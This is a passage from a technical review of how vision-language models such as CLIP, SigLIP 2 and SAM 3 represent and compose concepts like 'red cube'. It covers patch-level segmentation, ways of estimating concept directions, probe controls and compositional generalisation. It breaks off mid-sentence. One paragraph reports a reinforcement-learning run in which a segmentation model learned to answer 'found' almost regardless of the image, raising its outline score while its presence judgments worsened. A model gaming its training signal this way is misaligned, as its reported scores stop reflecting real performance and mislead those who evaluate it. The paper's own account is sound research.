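Zhao and colleagues searched for things that are both a table and game equipment by taking the larger of the two word vectors' values in each coordinate. A pixel's vector is at least as large as this maximum in every coordinate exactly when it is at least as large as both word vectors, so the operation is a true "and". In their example, it picked out a pool table. For "or", they took the smaller value in each coordinate, and combining "bicycle" and "canopy" this way highlighted a cart. This operation is less exact. If the vectors for "table" and "game equipment" were (2, 0) and (0, 3), the minimum would be (0, 0), which every pixel matches.

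Zhao and colleagues showed these combinations only as example heatmaps, and they combined kinds of object, not colours with shapes. The method also depends on its scoring function. When they tested versions of the model that scored pixels by cosine, those versions could not retrieve general categories for unfamiliar objects, because the cosine ignores vector length. CLIP uses the cosine, and its training imposes no such order on the coordinates, so there is no reason to expect the elementwise maximum of its vectors for "red" and "cube" to represent something that is both.

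*Concept Mask* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) is closer to what people do with CLIP. It trains a network on six million stock photographs with tags from a vocabulary of 18,000, pulling each image's vector towards a weighted sum of its tags' vectors. It then removes the step that averages over the picture, so that the network produces a vector e_ij at each position of a 10 × 10 grid. The inner products of the e_ij with a word vector w form an attention map for that word. The highest point of the map lay inside the right object 58% of the time, and further training with bounding boxes for 750 concepts raised this to 81%. Another network turns the coarse map into a sharp outline.

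Wang and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before outlining regions. The highest-scoring patch then gets a 1 even when the picture doesn't contain the concept, so they needed a separate check for whether the concept was present. On 80 everyday categories, 70% of the concepts that passed the check were in the picture, and the check found 63% of the concepts that were present.

### Why CLIP's patch vectors need repair

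CLIP's training compares captions only with the summary vector. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, explain what this means for the patches. In the last attention layer, each patch i has a value vector v_i, and a query for the whole image determines a weight a_i for each patch. In simplified form, the summary vector is

y = Σ a_i F(v_i),

where F is the final linear map. This describes the ResNet versions of CLIP, and Vision Transformers add further terms. Taking the inner product with a text vector t gives

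t · y = Σ a_i (t · F(v_i)).

Before rescaling, the image's score is thus a weighted average of its patches' scores. Training raises this average for the right caption, so the text influences the vectors F(v_i), but training doesn't specify which patches should score high.

The layer's own outputs work worse as patch vectors, though they are the obvious choice. As *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024) describes, each output is a weighted mixture of the value vectors of all patches. The weights depend on the patch's own query, but CLIP's training only used the query for the whole image. *Annotation Free Semantic Segmentation with Vision Foundation Models* (2024) found that the patches showing an object were typically the least similar to the object's own label, and that removing the network's final block of non-linear processing corrected this. *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free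 Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found "global patches" that receive high attention from all the others, which makes the patch vectors lose their local meaning.

Zhou and colleagues' fix, MaskCLIP, drops the queries and weights and uses F(v_i) as the vector for patch i. It needs no training, and a text vector, such as the one for "white car" or "red bus", can classify patches directly. Two optional steps clean up the maps. One makes predictions more similar for patches with similar keys (the vectors that queries are compared with), and the other discards any class whose confidence is below 0.5 everywhere in the image.

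Zhou and colleagues had first tried to fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on labelled regions. The encoder learned the labelled classes but did poorly on others, probably because its features no longer matched the text vectors after training. They got better results by using MaskCLIP's maps as labels to train a separate segmentation network. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, this network reached a mean IoU of 86.1% for classes without human labels, compared with 35.6% for the best earlier method, though the training images included those classes.

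MaskCLIP is still a standard baseline in 2026, but its maps are noisy. *CLIP-DINOiser* cleans them using the image encoder DINO, and *DeCLIP* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP so that its patch vectors follow the spatial layout found by another vision model. Both methods locate matches more accurately but leave the text vector unchanged, so a sharper map for "red cube" can still include a red curtain.

### Segmentation from noun phrases in 2025 and 2026

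SAM 3, a model from Meta, takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object. As Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe, it does not threshold a cosine map. One encoder processes the picture and another the phrase, and a further network then adjusts the image vectors in the light of the phrase. A set of learned slots, each of which can propose one object, reads the adjusted vectors and produces boxes, outlines and scores. A separate presence token estimates whether the picture contains the concept at all, and the final score of each proposal is

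P(concept is present) × P(proposal matches, given that the concept is present).

In SAM 3, image and text interact before the final comparison, so "red" can affect how the model processes the patches of a cube. This can't happen in CLIP, which computes the two vectors separately. The drawback is that SAM 3 has no usable shared embedding space. *Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Meets SAM3* (2026) compared SAM 3's image features directly with class names and got poor matches. Findings about concept directions in CLIP therefore need new experiments before they can be applied to SAM 3.

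Carion and colleagues also released a benchmark, SA-Co, with a subset for attributes. It includes phrases with a swapped adjective or noun, so that a picture of a pink rose may come with "red rose" or "pink flamingo". These are hard negatives, phrases that are close to the truth but don't apply. The benchmark measures outlines only on phrases that do apply, with an F1 score that falls for both missed and spurious objects. It measures decisions about presence with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for chance. The combined score is the product of the two. On the attributes subset the results were:

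| | Outlines (F1) | Presence (correlation) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2, best earlier system | 56.2 | 0.63 | 35.6 |
| SAM 3 | 72.0 | 0.76 | 54.9 |
| Humans | 84.4 | 0.95 | 80.2 |

If SAM 3 kept its own outlines but judged whether a concept is present as well as people do, its combined score would be about 68. If it kept its own judgments but used human outlines, the score would be about 64, so recognition accounts for more of the gap than outlining does. The score is also weaker evidence about binding than it may seem, because it doesn't separate pictures with nothing red in them from pictures where something other than the rose is red.

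Hard negatives are important in training because they teach the model when not to outline anything. In shorter training runs, Carion and colleagues raised the number of hard negatives from 0 to 30 per image, and the presence correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.68. The model could already outline things well without them, and its outline score barely changed, from 62.4 to 62.8. SAM 3.1, which Meta released in March 2026, mainly speeds up the tracking of many objects in video.

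*Falcon Perception* (2026) goes further in mixing text and image, with a single network that processes both from the first layer. It also introduced PBench, a benchmark that sorts phrases by what a model needs to understand. Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon Perception-HD*, improved the model with reinforcement learning and reported these F1 scores for its outlines, alongside those of SAM 3 and Qwen3-VL-30B, a much larger general-purpose model:

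| The phrase specifies | Example | SAM 3 | Falcon Perception-HD | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an object | "box" | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
| an attribute | "purple box" | 54.4 | 64.2 | 68.8 |
| text on the object | "ACME box" | 24.6 | 40.4 | 61.2 |
| a position | "bottle on the right" | 31.6 | 54.7 | 52.9 |
| a relation | "person holding umbrella" | 33.3 | 51.8 | 55.2 |

SAM 3 scores ten points lower on phrases with attributes than on plain objects, while the other two models lose less than a point. The Falcon team built the benchmark and sorted their training phrases into the same five levels, which gives their model an advantage but doesn't explain why Qwen3-VL-30B's score also drops so little. The result also doesn't prove that Falcon Perception-HD detects composed concepts more reliably than SAM 3. On SA-Co's attributes subset, its outlines are about as good as SAM 3's (71.2 against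 72.0 on the measure in the earlier table), but its presence correlation is only 0.60.

Chaybouti and colleagues show that outline scores alone can mislead. Their reinforcement learning used only phrases that applied to the picture, and in one version the model came to output "found" almost regardless of what the picture showed. Its average presence correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.39, while its F1 score rose from 67.0 to 73.3. They fixed this by excluding the decision about presence from the training signal.

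SAM 3 can also match a phrase to an object because of misleading visual cues. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited images so that an object stayed in place while its surface, surroundings or material suggested something else. They tested 2,146 cases, each with one correct phrase and one misleading phrase. Given a teddy bear in a snowy scene, SAM 3 correctly outlined the toy for "teddy bear", but also outlined it with high confidence for "polar bear". Models often produced accurate outlines for the misleading phrases, so an accurate outline is weak evidence that the model has recognised the concept.

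The opposite error also occurs. *TAG* (2026) found that SAM 3 mostly fails by confusing the categories of whole objects or scoring the correct category below the threshold, and rarely by drawing ragged outlines. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found that for concepts such as camouflaged objects, part of the network locates the concept correctly, but a low presence score suppresses the detection.

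Intersecting two masks from such a model is difficult because it requires a good mask for "red" alone. *CASE* (2026), which uses example images instead of phrases, reports that models have particular difficulty grouping objects of different kinds by a shared attribute.

### What isolating a region solves

A program can also look for a red cube by finding every cube, cropping each one out of the picture, and keeping those that are red. When a crop shows a single object, the program only needs to recognise red and cube separately, which CLIP does well. In the picture with the blue cube and red sphere, the crop around the cube contains nothing red. *Auto-Comp* (2026) found that distracting surroundings made attribute binding harder for models, and cropping removes them.

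*SANEval* (2026) uses this method to check generated images. It detects and crops each object, then asks a vision-language model a question such as "What color is the dress?" without revealing the expected answer. If the detector misses an object, *SANEval* gives the attribute a score of zero, so a detection failure counts as a binding failure.

Patch vectors selected from an encoded image can contain information from outside the region, because attention has already mixed information between patches. Cropping the region first and encoding only the crop prevents this.

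Crops are also rarely as clean as in the example. The box around one person in a crowd includes parts of others, and if they wear different colours, the binding problem occurs again inside the box. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies this situation in models that generate text. These models may give one object the colour of a neighbour of the same kind. The effect of cropping varied by model, and the study suggests looking for methods that point to the target while keeping the rest of the image.

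An exact outline of an object excludes neighbouring objects but still includes the object's own parts. As Wang and colleagues point out, the pixels of a face also belong to a person, so regions for wholes and parts always overlap. The region for a person in a red shirt contains a lot of red, and the outline does not show whether "red" describes the person or the shirt.

Relations are even harder to match, because "person holding umbrella" describes two regions together. A crop of the person may cut off the umbrella, and if a crop includes people and umbrellas, the program must still determine who is holding what. A program could score pairs of regions, but it would need a representation of the relation, including which object plays which role. A similarity map for one phrase does not provide that.

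Carion and colleagues handle such queries with a language model that can also process images. The model breaks the query into noun phrases, passes them to SAM 3, checks the resulting outlines and tries again if they are unsatisfactory. On the validation set of ReasonSeg, a benchmark whose queries require reasoning, this combination scored 77.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model. The best earlier system scored 65.0.

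## How are concept directions found, and what does a successful probe show?

A search for "red cube" needs no labelled pictures, because the phrase's vector serves as the direction. Researchers with labelled pictures can instead compute a direction from the image embeddings. Several formulas do this, and they can give different directions, especially for concepts that often occur together, such as beards and neckties in photographs of celebrities.

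### Five ways to estimate a direction

Because of the offset between CLIP's image and text embeddings, which *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) traces to the training loss, a text vector combines what all texts have in common with what is specific to the phrase. *Hide and Seek* (2026) isolates the specific part by subtraction:

d_red = t_red − μ_text,

where t_red is the embedding of a phrase about something red and μ_text is the mean embedding of a large, varied set of words. This assumes that redness shifts image embeddings away from their own mean in the same direction as it shifts text embeddings away from theirs.

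A concept direction computed from text may not work on images. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) tested directions in a model that generates both. A direction for formality, computed from text, also worked on images, but the direction from English to Chinese mostly added lettering to them. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP and three similar models in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They found that almost every direction in their sparse dictionaries was active almost exclusively for images or for texts.

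With labelled images, the simplest estimator is the difference of group means:

d = μ₊ − μ₋,

the mean embedding of images that show the concept minus the mean of those that don't. To turn it into a classifier, take the inner product of each embedding with d and put the threshold halfway between the values for the two means. The estimator assumes that the groups differ, on average, only in the concept. On a complete grid with equally many images per cell, this is true of colour and shape, and d points the same way as the ideal word.

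A logistic probe finds a vector w and a number b that minimise

−mean over positives of log σ(w · y + b) − mean over negatives of log(1 − σ(w · y + b)),

where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns a score into a probability. The concept direction is w. This estimator assumes that whatever best separates the two groups is the concept. With few examples, a great many vectors separate them perfectly. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on 50 positive and 50 negative images each, using activations from ResNet-50. Every probe classified all its training images correctly. In that situation the length of w can grow without limit, so only its direction means anything, and even the direction depends partly on the optimisation algorithm.

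A concept activation vector (CAV) is less a separate formula than a use for one. It is Kim and colleagues' name for the directions they take from linear classifiers, and later papers also apply it to the difference of means. What their method adds is a test of the network's sensitivity. If h is the part of the network that computes the score for "zebra" from the activation y, and v is the CAV for "striped", then

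S = ∇h(y) · v

measures how much the zebra score changes when the activation moves slightly towards "striped". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S is positive. Reading it as sensitivity to stripes assumes that v represents stripes and nothing else.

These estimators are closely related. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that FastCAV, which subtracts the mean of all images from the mean of the concept images, equals half the difference of group means when the groups are the same size. Ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on long weight vectors, approaches the same direction when the penalty is large. *ConEx* (2026) favors the difference of means on the grounds that it is more robust to perturbations than a classifier's weights.

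All of these methods consider one concept at a time. Joint regression fits the embeddings to all the labels at once. Let L be a matrix with a row for each of n images and a column for each concept, containing 1 where the image shows the concept and 0 elsewhere, and let E hold the image embeddings as rows. After subtracting the mean of each column from both, the solution is

B = (LᵀL / n + αI)⁻¹ (LᵀE / n).

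Row k of B estimates how the embedding changes when concept k is present and the other labels stay the same. The penalty α keeps the estimates stable when concepts are rare or closely correlated. I is the identity matrix. The method assumes that the effects of concepts are additive. It also needs a label for every concept on every image, and it can't correct for unlabelled concepts.

### When red things tend to be square

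Suppose that red has the direction e₁ = (1, 0) and square has the direction e₂ = (0, 1), and that an embedding is the sum of the directions for what the picture shows. A collection of 100 pictures contains the following:

| Object | Pictures | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| red and square | 40 | (1, 1) |
| red, not square | 10 | (1, 0) |
| square, not red | 10 | (0, 1) |
| neither | 40 | (0, 0) |

Suppose red objects are square 80% of the time and other objects are square 20% of the time. The mean for red objects is (1, 0.8) and the mean for the others is (0, 0.2), so the difference is (1, 0.6), or e₁ + 0.6 e₂. Its cosine with the true direction, e₁, is 1 / √1.36 ≈ 0.86. The direction found for red includes squareness because the two occur together in the pictures, which is an example of confounding.

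Collecting more pictures of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate vary less around (1, 0.6). *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the variance of CAVs falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples used for comparison.

Joint regression compares objects that differ in one concept but match on the other. A red square minus a square that isn't red is (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), and a red circle minus an object that is neither red nor square is also (1, 0). The embeddings here are identical to the labels, so LᵀL / n and LᵀE / n are both the matrix with rows (0.25, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.25). With α = 0 the two cancel, and B has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the true directions.

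The penalty brings back some of the error. With α = 0.01, the row for red is about (0.94, 0.03), still nearly perfect. With a very large α, it becomes proportional to (0.25, 0.15), which is again the direction of the difference of means. Joint regression also needs some pictures of objects that are red but not square, or square but not red. If every red object were square and every square object red, the two columns of labels would be identical, and no method could determine from these pictures which part of the embedding belongs to which concept.

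A probe may have the same problem. Without noise, a classifier can separate red from the rest using the first coordinate alone. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each coordinate, a least-squares linear probe for red has the direction (1, 0.37), because squareness is useful evidence when the colour is hard to read. This helps someone who only wants to find red objects in similar pictures, but it causes errors when the pictures change and misleads anyone who takes the vector to mean red.

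Confounded directions can also distort composed queries. The difference of means for square is (0.6, 1), so adding it to the one for red gives (1.6, 1.6). Each vector already contains part of the other, so the sum counts that part again. This is harmless here because (1.6, 1.6) points the same way as (1, 1). But suppose shiny is a third attribute, unrelated to the others and perpendicular to both. The query "shiny red square" then has weights of 1 for shiny, 1.6 for red and 1.6 for square. A matte red square scores 3.2 and a shiny red circle scores 2.6, although each lacks exactly one attribute and both would score 2 with the true directions.

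If the query excludes an attribute, the shared part cancels instead. "Shiny and red but not square" gives weights of 1 for shiny, 0.4 for red and −0.4 for square, so a shiny blue square scores 0.6 and a matte red circle scores 0.4. With the true directions the scores would be 0 and 1, so confounding reverses the ranking.

### ConceptBasis

*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) combines joint regression with extra training that pushes the concept directions apart. It uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, and SigLIP 2, a newer encoder of the same general kind as CLIP. A language model that can process images proposed short descriptions such as "fuzzy", and Zhou and Gerych merged synonyms and kept the 256 most common concepts. The language model then answered yes or no for every concept on every image, giving the 18,211 training images an average of 22.5 positive labels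 each.

SigLIP 2 stays frozen. Two small networks, called adapters, reduce its image and caption embeddings from 1,536 numbers to 256. Training mostly uses the ordinary loss for matching images with captions. After each pass through the data, an additional step estimates the concept directions by joint regression and adjusts the adapters to reduce the squared cosines between those directions.

The main test gives the program ten attributes of a photograph. It adds up the photograph's scores along the ten directions, after putting the scores on a common scale, and does the same for 277 other photographs. Recall@5 is the fraction of queries for which the right photograph is among the top five. None of the kinds of object in this test occurred in training. Overlap is the root-mean-square cosine between different concept directions:

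| Adapters trained for | Estimator of the directions | Overlap | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| matching only | group means | .171 | .572 |
| matching only | joint regression | .111 | .575 |
| matching only | joint regression, then made perpendicular | 0 | .657 |
| matching and separate group means | group means | .124 | .620 |
| matching and separate group means | joint regression | .109 | .518 |
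| matching and separate joint-regression directions (ConceptBasis) | joint regression | .057 | .728 |
| matching and adding up attributes | joint regression | .104 | .822 |

Of the two methods that separate the directions they estimate, ConceptBasis has lower overlap (.057 versus .124) and higher recall (.728 versus .620). Ordinary retrieval between images and captions is almost the same for both (.967 versus .968). Random directions in 256 dimensions would have an overlap of about .063, so ConceptBasis reduces overlap to roughly the level of chance.

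Replacing group means with joint regression did little for composition on its own. With adapters that had only learned matching, it removed a third of the overlap but raised recall by just .003. So the confounding in the invented example is real, but correcting it accounts for very little of the gain on THINGS, most of which came from changing the embeddings. Good composition also doesn't require low overlap, since the adapters trained directly on adding up attributes had the best recall with nearly twice the overlap of ConceptBasis.

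The results also describe the adapters' output rather than SigLIP 2's own embeddings. Each adapter is a non-linear network, so a linear readout of its output is a non-linear readout of the SigLIP 2 embedding. The experiment shows that a small network can rearrange SigLIP 2's embeddings so that concept directions are nearly perpendicular, but not that they were nearly perpendicular to begin with. Even the baseline figures come from embeddings that have passed through an adapter. This hardly matters to someone building a search engine, who can include the adapters in the product, but ConceptBasis doesn't describe the embedding space of a system that already uses SigLIP 2 without them.

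Group means, the simpler estimator, detected single concepts better than ConceptBasis did. Zhou and Gerych measured how well each direction ranked images with its concept above images without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Group means scored 0.907 and ConceptBasis 0.868. Zhou and Gerych expected this, because correlated concepts can help group means detect the target concept. They also caution that the labels may contain the language model's mistakes and that the regression controls only for the 256 concepts on the list.

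### How reliable are concept activation vectors?

Confounding also affects CAVs from trained networks. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on synthetic pictures in which they controlled how often red and triangle occurred together. As the association grew stronger, the CAVs for the two concepts became more similar, and they were almost identical when red and triangle always occurred together. In a version where triangles were the only red shapes, the class "striped triangles" appeared sensitive to red, judging by its TCAV scores. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures of striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably wasn't using colour.

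Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained probes without any pictures of the concept. For a concept such as horses, they trained an ordinary probe and collected the horse-free pictures that it wrongly classified as containing horses. They then trained a second probe to separate these mistakes from other horse-free pictures. Averaged over the 148 concepts, the second probes detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. A probe can therefore be quite accurate without being trained on any pictures of the concept. The vectors of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute to shared reliance on misleading cues, such as roads for cars. But some of that similarity must come from the procedure, because the second probe is trained to pick out pictures that score high on the first.

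The choice of negative examples is just as important. If embeddings are exactly additive and the negatives for "red cube" are all the other colour-shape combinations in equal numbers, the difference of means points along u_red + u_cube. If the negatives are only red spheres and red cylinders, red cancels and the result is a direction for cube. Nicolson and colleagues saw a related effect with medical concepts in images of skin lesions. Their probes reached 50% to 65% accuracy with random images as negatives, and 60% to 75% with images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept. Concluding from the first result that the network hadn't learned the concepts would have been a mistake, though *FastCAV* (2025) describes this as the usual interpretation of low accuracy.

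Probe scores can also change when the network doesn't. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) studied a skin-cancer classifier whose training images didn't include a certain microscope artefact. They added the artefact to test images, increasingly to those showing melanoma. As its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the linear probe assigned it up to 12% of the total importance of all the concepts. Their own method, which divides the variance of the activations among all the concepts jointly, assigned it less than 1%. In simulations, some standard joint estimates also avoided this rise, but the best of them needed about 5,000 images to match the accuracy their method reached with a few hundred.

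One remedy is to penalize overlap between the vectors when calculating CAVs, as Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) do in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. On CelebA, this made the vectors for 40 attributes nearly perpendicular, and they detected their concepts nearly as well as before. But perpendicular vectors can still be wrong. In the example with red and square, the perpendicular pair closest to (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is correct only because the true directions were perpendicular. If a network represents beards and moustaches along overlapping directions, the penalty moves the estimates away from the true directions.

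Simple probes can still be useful. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested the direction for "dog" on all 1,000 of ResNet-50's classes. With every estimator they tried, moving along it raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes, so even an imperfect vector captured something about dogs. Nicolson and colleagues also defend the use of CAVs, and recommend comparing several layers and checking whether related concepts have similar vectors. A probe takes little compute and is often accurate, which is enough for sorting pictures that resemble its training data. The criticism applies when someone names the vector and draws conclusions about the network from it.

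### Controls for a successful probe

High accuracy on new pictures shows that a weighted sum of the embedding's components predicts the label for pictures of that kind. To learn more, researchers compare the probe with controls that each rule out a different explanation for its accuracy.

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels. *To See or To Please* (2026) trained probes on three vision-language models to tell whether the model had received the real picture or a blank one. The best probes were at least 99% accurate, while probes trained on random labels were at chance. Shuffling helps catch errors such as test examples leaking into the training data. But if each picture gets its own random label, no probe, however flexible, can predict the labels of new pictures better than chance, so the control provides little evidence about what the probe could have memorised.

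Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, introduced in 2019 for language models, address memorisation. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can then succeed on new sentences by memorising words, without any knowledge of grammar. Selectivity is the difference:

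selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed vision-language models for the answers to multiple-choice questions and found selectivity above 25 percentage points at one position in the sequence and below 10 at another. For composed concepts, a similar control would give each of the 24 colour-shape combinations a random label and test the probe on new pictures of the same combinations. If the probe learned these labels as easily as "red cube or not", its success on red cubes would be weak evidence that the encoder represents them in any special way.

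High selectivity doesn't rule out confounding. A probe for red that relies partly on squareness can still be highly selective, scoring well on the real task and badly on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

Another control replaces the trained encoder with one whose weights are random. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, did this for CLIP and other vision encoders, and also tried linear probes on the pixels of shrunken pictures. The figures below are R², the share of the variation in the factors that the probe predicts:

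| Pictures | Trained CLIP | Untrained CLIP | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes (single rendered objects) | .96 | .97 | 1.00 |
| MPI3D (realistic renderings) | .76 | .51 | .64 |
| dSprites (simple flat shapes) | .30 | .04 | .50 |
| SVG-World (cartoon scenes) | .87 | .45 | .99 |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | .41 | .12 | not tested |

On 3D Shapes, a successful probe is no evidence that CLIP learned anything, since the untrained network does just as well. The factors here include colours and size but not the kind of shape, and each is nearly a weighted sum of the pixels. Random networks can also succeed more generally, because a weighted sum of enough random non-linear features can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of the picture.

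On the other datasets training helps, although raw pixels still beat trained CLIP on dSprites and SVG-World. The measured benefit of training depends on how the probe's penalty is set. On SVG-World, a probe on an untrained version of another encoder, DINOv3, had an R² of .33 with a fixed penalty and .66 with a penalty tuned to the data. The probes on CelebA used a fixed penalty, so the advantage of training may be smaller there than it appears.

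Kutluozen and colleagues also reverse the probe to measure how much of the variation in the embeddings the factors explain. This share can be tiny even when a probe is perfect, for example if a few coordinates record the factors exactly and thousands of others vary for unrelated reasons. On SVG-World, the factors explained 17% of the variation in trained CLIP's embeddings, compared with 2% for the untrained network. Training therefore increased the share, but most of the variation still came from other things. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that an accurate probe is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation.

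Testing a probe on held-out combinations shows whether it has learned the individual values or only the pairings in its training data. This test also needs an untrained encoder for comparison. When Kutluozen and colleagues left half the combinations of two factors in 3D Shapes out of the probes' training data, probes on trained CLIP reached an R² of .95 on the missing combinations, but probes on untrained CLIP reached .97.

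## Do probes trained on some combinations work on new ones?

Nobody can train a "red cube" probe on a collection that contains no pictures of red cubes. But a researcher can train separate probes for colour and shape on the red spheres, blue cubes and other objects that it does contain. A new picture then counts as a red cube if the colour probe predicts "red" and the shape probe predicts "cube". This works only if both probes are right about a combination missing from their training data. Kutluozen and colleagues' probes did this on 3D Shapes, even with an untrained network, but the factors there were easy to read from the pixels, and probes often fail on harder pictures.

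Researchers test this on grids of factor combinations, where each picture has only one colour, one shape and one value of every other factor, so the tests can't measure binding.

### More pictures or more pairings

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers from scratch so that they could control every combination in the training data. The network had a separate linear output layer for each of two factors. In the basic setting, each factor had three values, and each value occurred with only two values of the other factor, so training included six of the nine combinations. The network was almost always right about those six. On the other three, its accuracy at recognising coloured handwritten digits fell by about 78%, to below chance. This is probably because the network used colour to predict the digit. Each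 colour occurred with only two of the three digits in training, so the network would have learned to rule out the third, which is the correct answer in the new combination.

Using up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations didn't help. Accuracy on new combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. In that experiment, each value occurred with only one value of the other factor, so the two factors were completely confounded, which makes the result less surprising. Uselis and colleagues found stronger evidence on MPI3D, where they used two pairings per value and still saw no benefit from more pictures.

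Training on more combinations did improve accuracy on new ones. With 60,000 training images of coloured digits in both cases, accuracy on new combinations rose from 66.0% when the network was trained on 40% of the combinations to 95.1% when it was trained on 80%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test combinations to choose when to stop training. Web data also lacks many combinations. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, plausible pairings such as "melted apple" rarely or never occur.

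Uselis and colleagues trained further probes on pictures of all the combinations to find out whether the network lacked the information or failed to use it. When the network was trained on fewer than 10% of combinations, even these probes were less than 80% accurate. When it was trained on 25% to 75% of them, the probes reached 100% accuracy, but the network's own output layers were only 60% to 80% accurate on new combinations. Above 75%, the embeddings were close to sums of one vector per value, and accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets. Perfect accuracy from a probe trained on every combination is therefore poor evidence that a probe trained on some of them will work on the rest.

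The same researchers also trained probes on frozen encoders, using a set of abstract shapes that are hard to tell apart. Here the combinations are new to the probe, though the encoder may have met similar ones in its own training. The table gives accuracy on new combinations for linear probes and, after the slash, for small neural networks with two hidden layers:

| Encoder | 25% of combinations seen | 50% | 75% | 93% |
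|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | .61 / .64 | .70 / .74 | .75 / .79 | .76 / .84 |
| DINO ViT-L | .68 / .70 | .78 / .83 | .84 / .91 | .86 / .95 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | .59 / .55 | .67 / .65 | .75 / .75 | .79 / .82 |

When the share of pairings included in training rises from 75% to 93%, CLIP's linear probe gains only one point, while the non-linear probe gains five. By that stage, missing pairings can't be the main obstacle for the linear probe, and some of the information is in a form that a weighted sum can't use.

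*KamonBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese family crests composed using a grammar, found a similar drop with encoders trained on the benchmark. Linear probes almost perfectly identified the container around a design and the modifier applied to it, but they were less accurate on the motif, especially in combinations not seen in training.

### Filling the gaps with sums

If embeddings are exactly sums, simple arithmetic gives the missing vectors. Suppose the training pictures show red cubes, red spheres, blue spheres, blue cylinders, green cylinders and green cubes. Then

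red cylinder = red sphere − blue sphere + blue cylinder,

because blue and sphere cancel. Uselis and colleagues prove that with exact sums, and value vectors that are otherwise independent of each other, two pairings per value are enough to construct probes that are right on the whole grid.

Whether two pairings per value are enough depends on which pairings they are. In the proof, the pairings form a single chain that links all the values. If red and blue things are instead always cubes or spheres, and green and yellow things are always cones or cylinders, each value still has two pairings, but no combination of the observed vectors gives a red cone.

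Real embeddings are only roughly additive, and the errors accumulate along the chain. With ten values per factor, reaching some combinations takes at least nine observed vectors. When Uselis and colleagues tried the method on frozen encoders with two pairings per value, the best encoder exceeded 90% on at least one factor in every dataset, but no encoder was perfect on every factor and dataset. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation.

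An ordinary probe doesn't do this arithmetic, and it can fail even when the sums are exact. In this invented example, red differs from blue by (4, 0) for both shapes:

| | Sphere | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | (0, 0) | (3, 2) |
| Red | (4, 0) | (7, 2) |

A perfect linear probe for colour exists, since 2x − 3y is 0 for both blue objects and 8 for both red ones. But suppose the training pictures include no red spheres. When a straight boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent gradually approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which is the one farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. Here the nearest examples are the red cube at (7, 2) and the blue cube at (3, 2), so the boundary is the vertical line x = 5. The red sphere has x = 4, so the probe classifies it as blue. Vector arithmetic would have placed the red sphere correctly, at (7, 2) − (3, 2) + (0,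 0) = (4, 0).

The probe fails because the step from sphere to cube, (3, 2), runs partly in the same direction as the step from blue to red. If the shape step were (0, 2), the four vectors would be the corners of a rectangle. A probe trained on any three of them would then learn the boundary x = 2, which also classifies the fourth correctly.

### Why reliable probes require right angles

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis and colleagues start from the other end. They assume that ordinary probes do generalise and ask what the embeddings must then look like. They set three conditions:

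- Divisibility: for every combination, the space contains some region where all the probes give the right answers. There must be a place where the colour probe answers "red" and the shape probe answers "cube".
- Transferability: probes trained on any permitted set of combinations are right about every combination in the grid.
- Stability: if two people train a probe for the same factor on different permitted sets, their probes assign the same probabilities to every picture.

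Transferability already implies divisibility, but divisibility is useful by itself for working out how many dimensions are necessary.

The theorem covers k factors with two values each and linear probes trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The permitted training sets can be all those with 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half the grid. Alternatively, each can consist of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single factor. If the three conditions hold, every embedding is a sum

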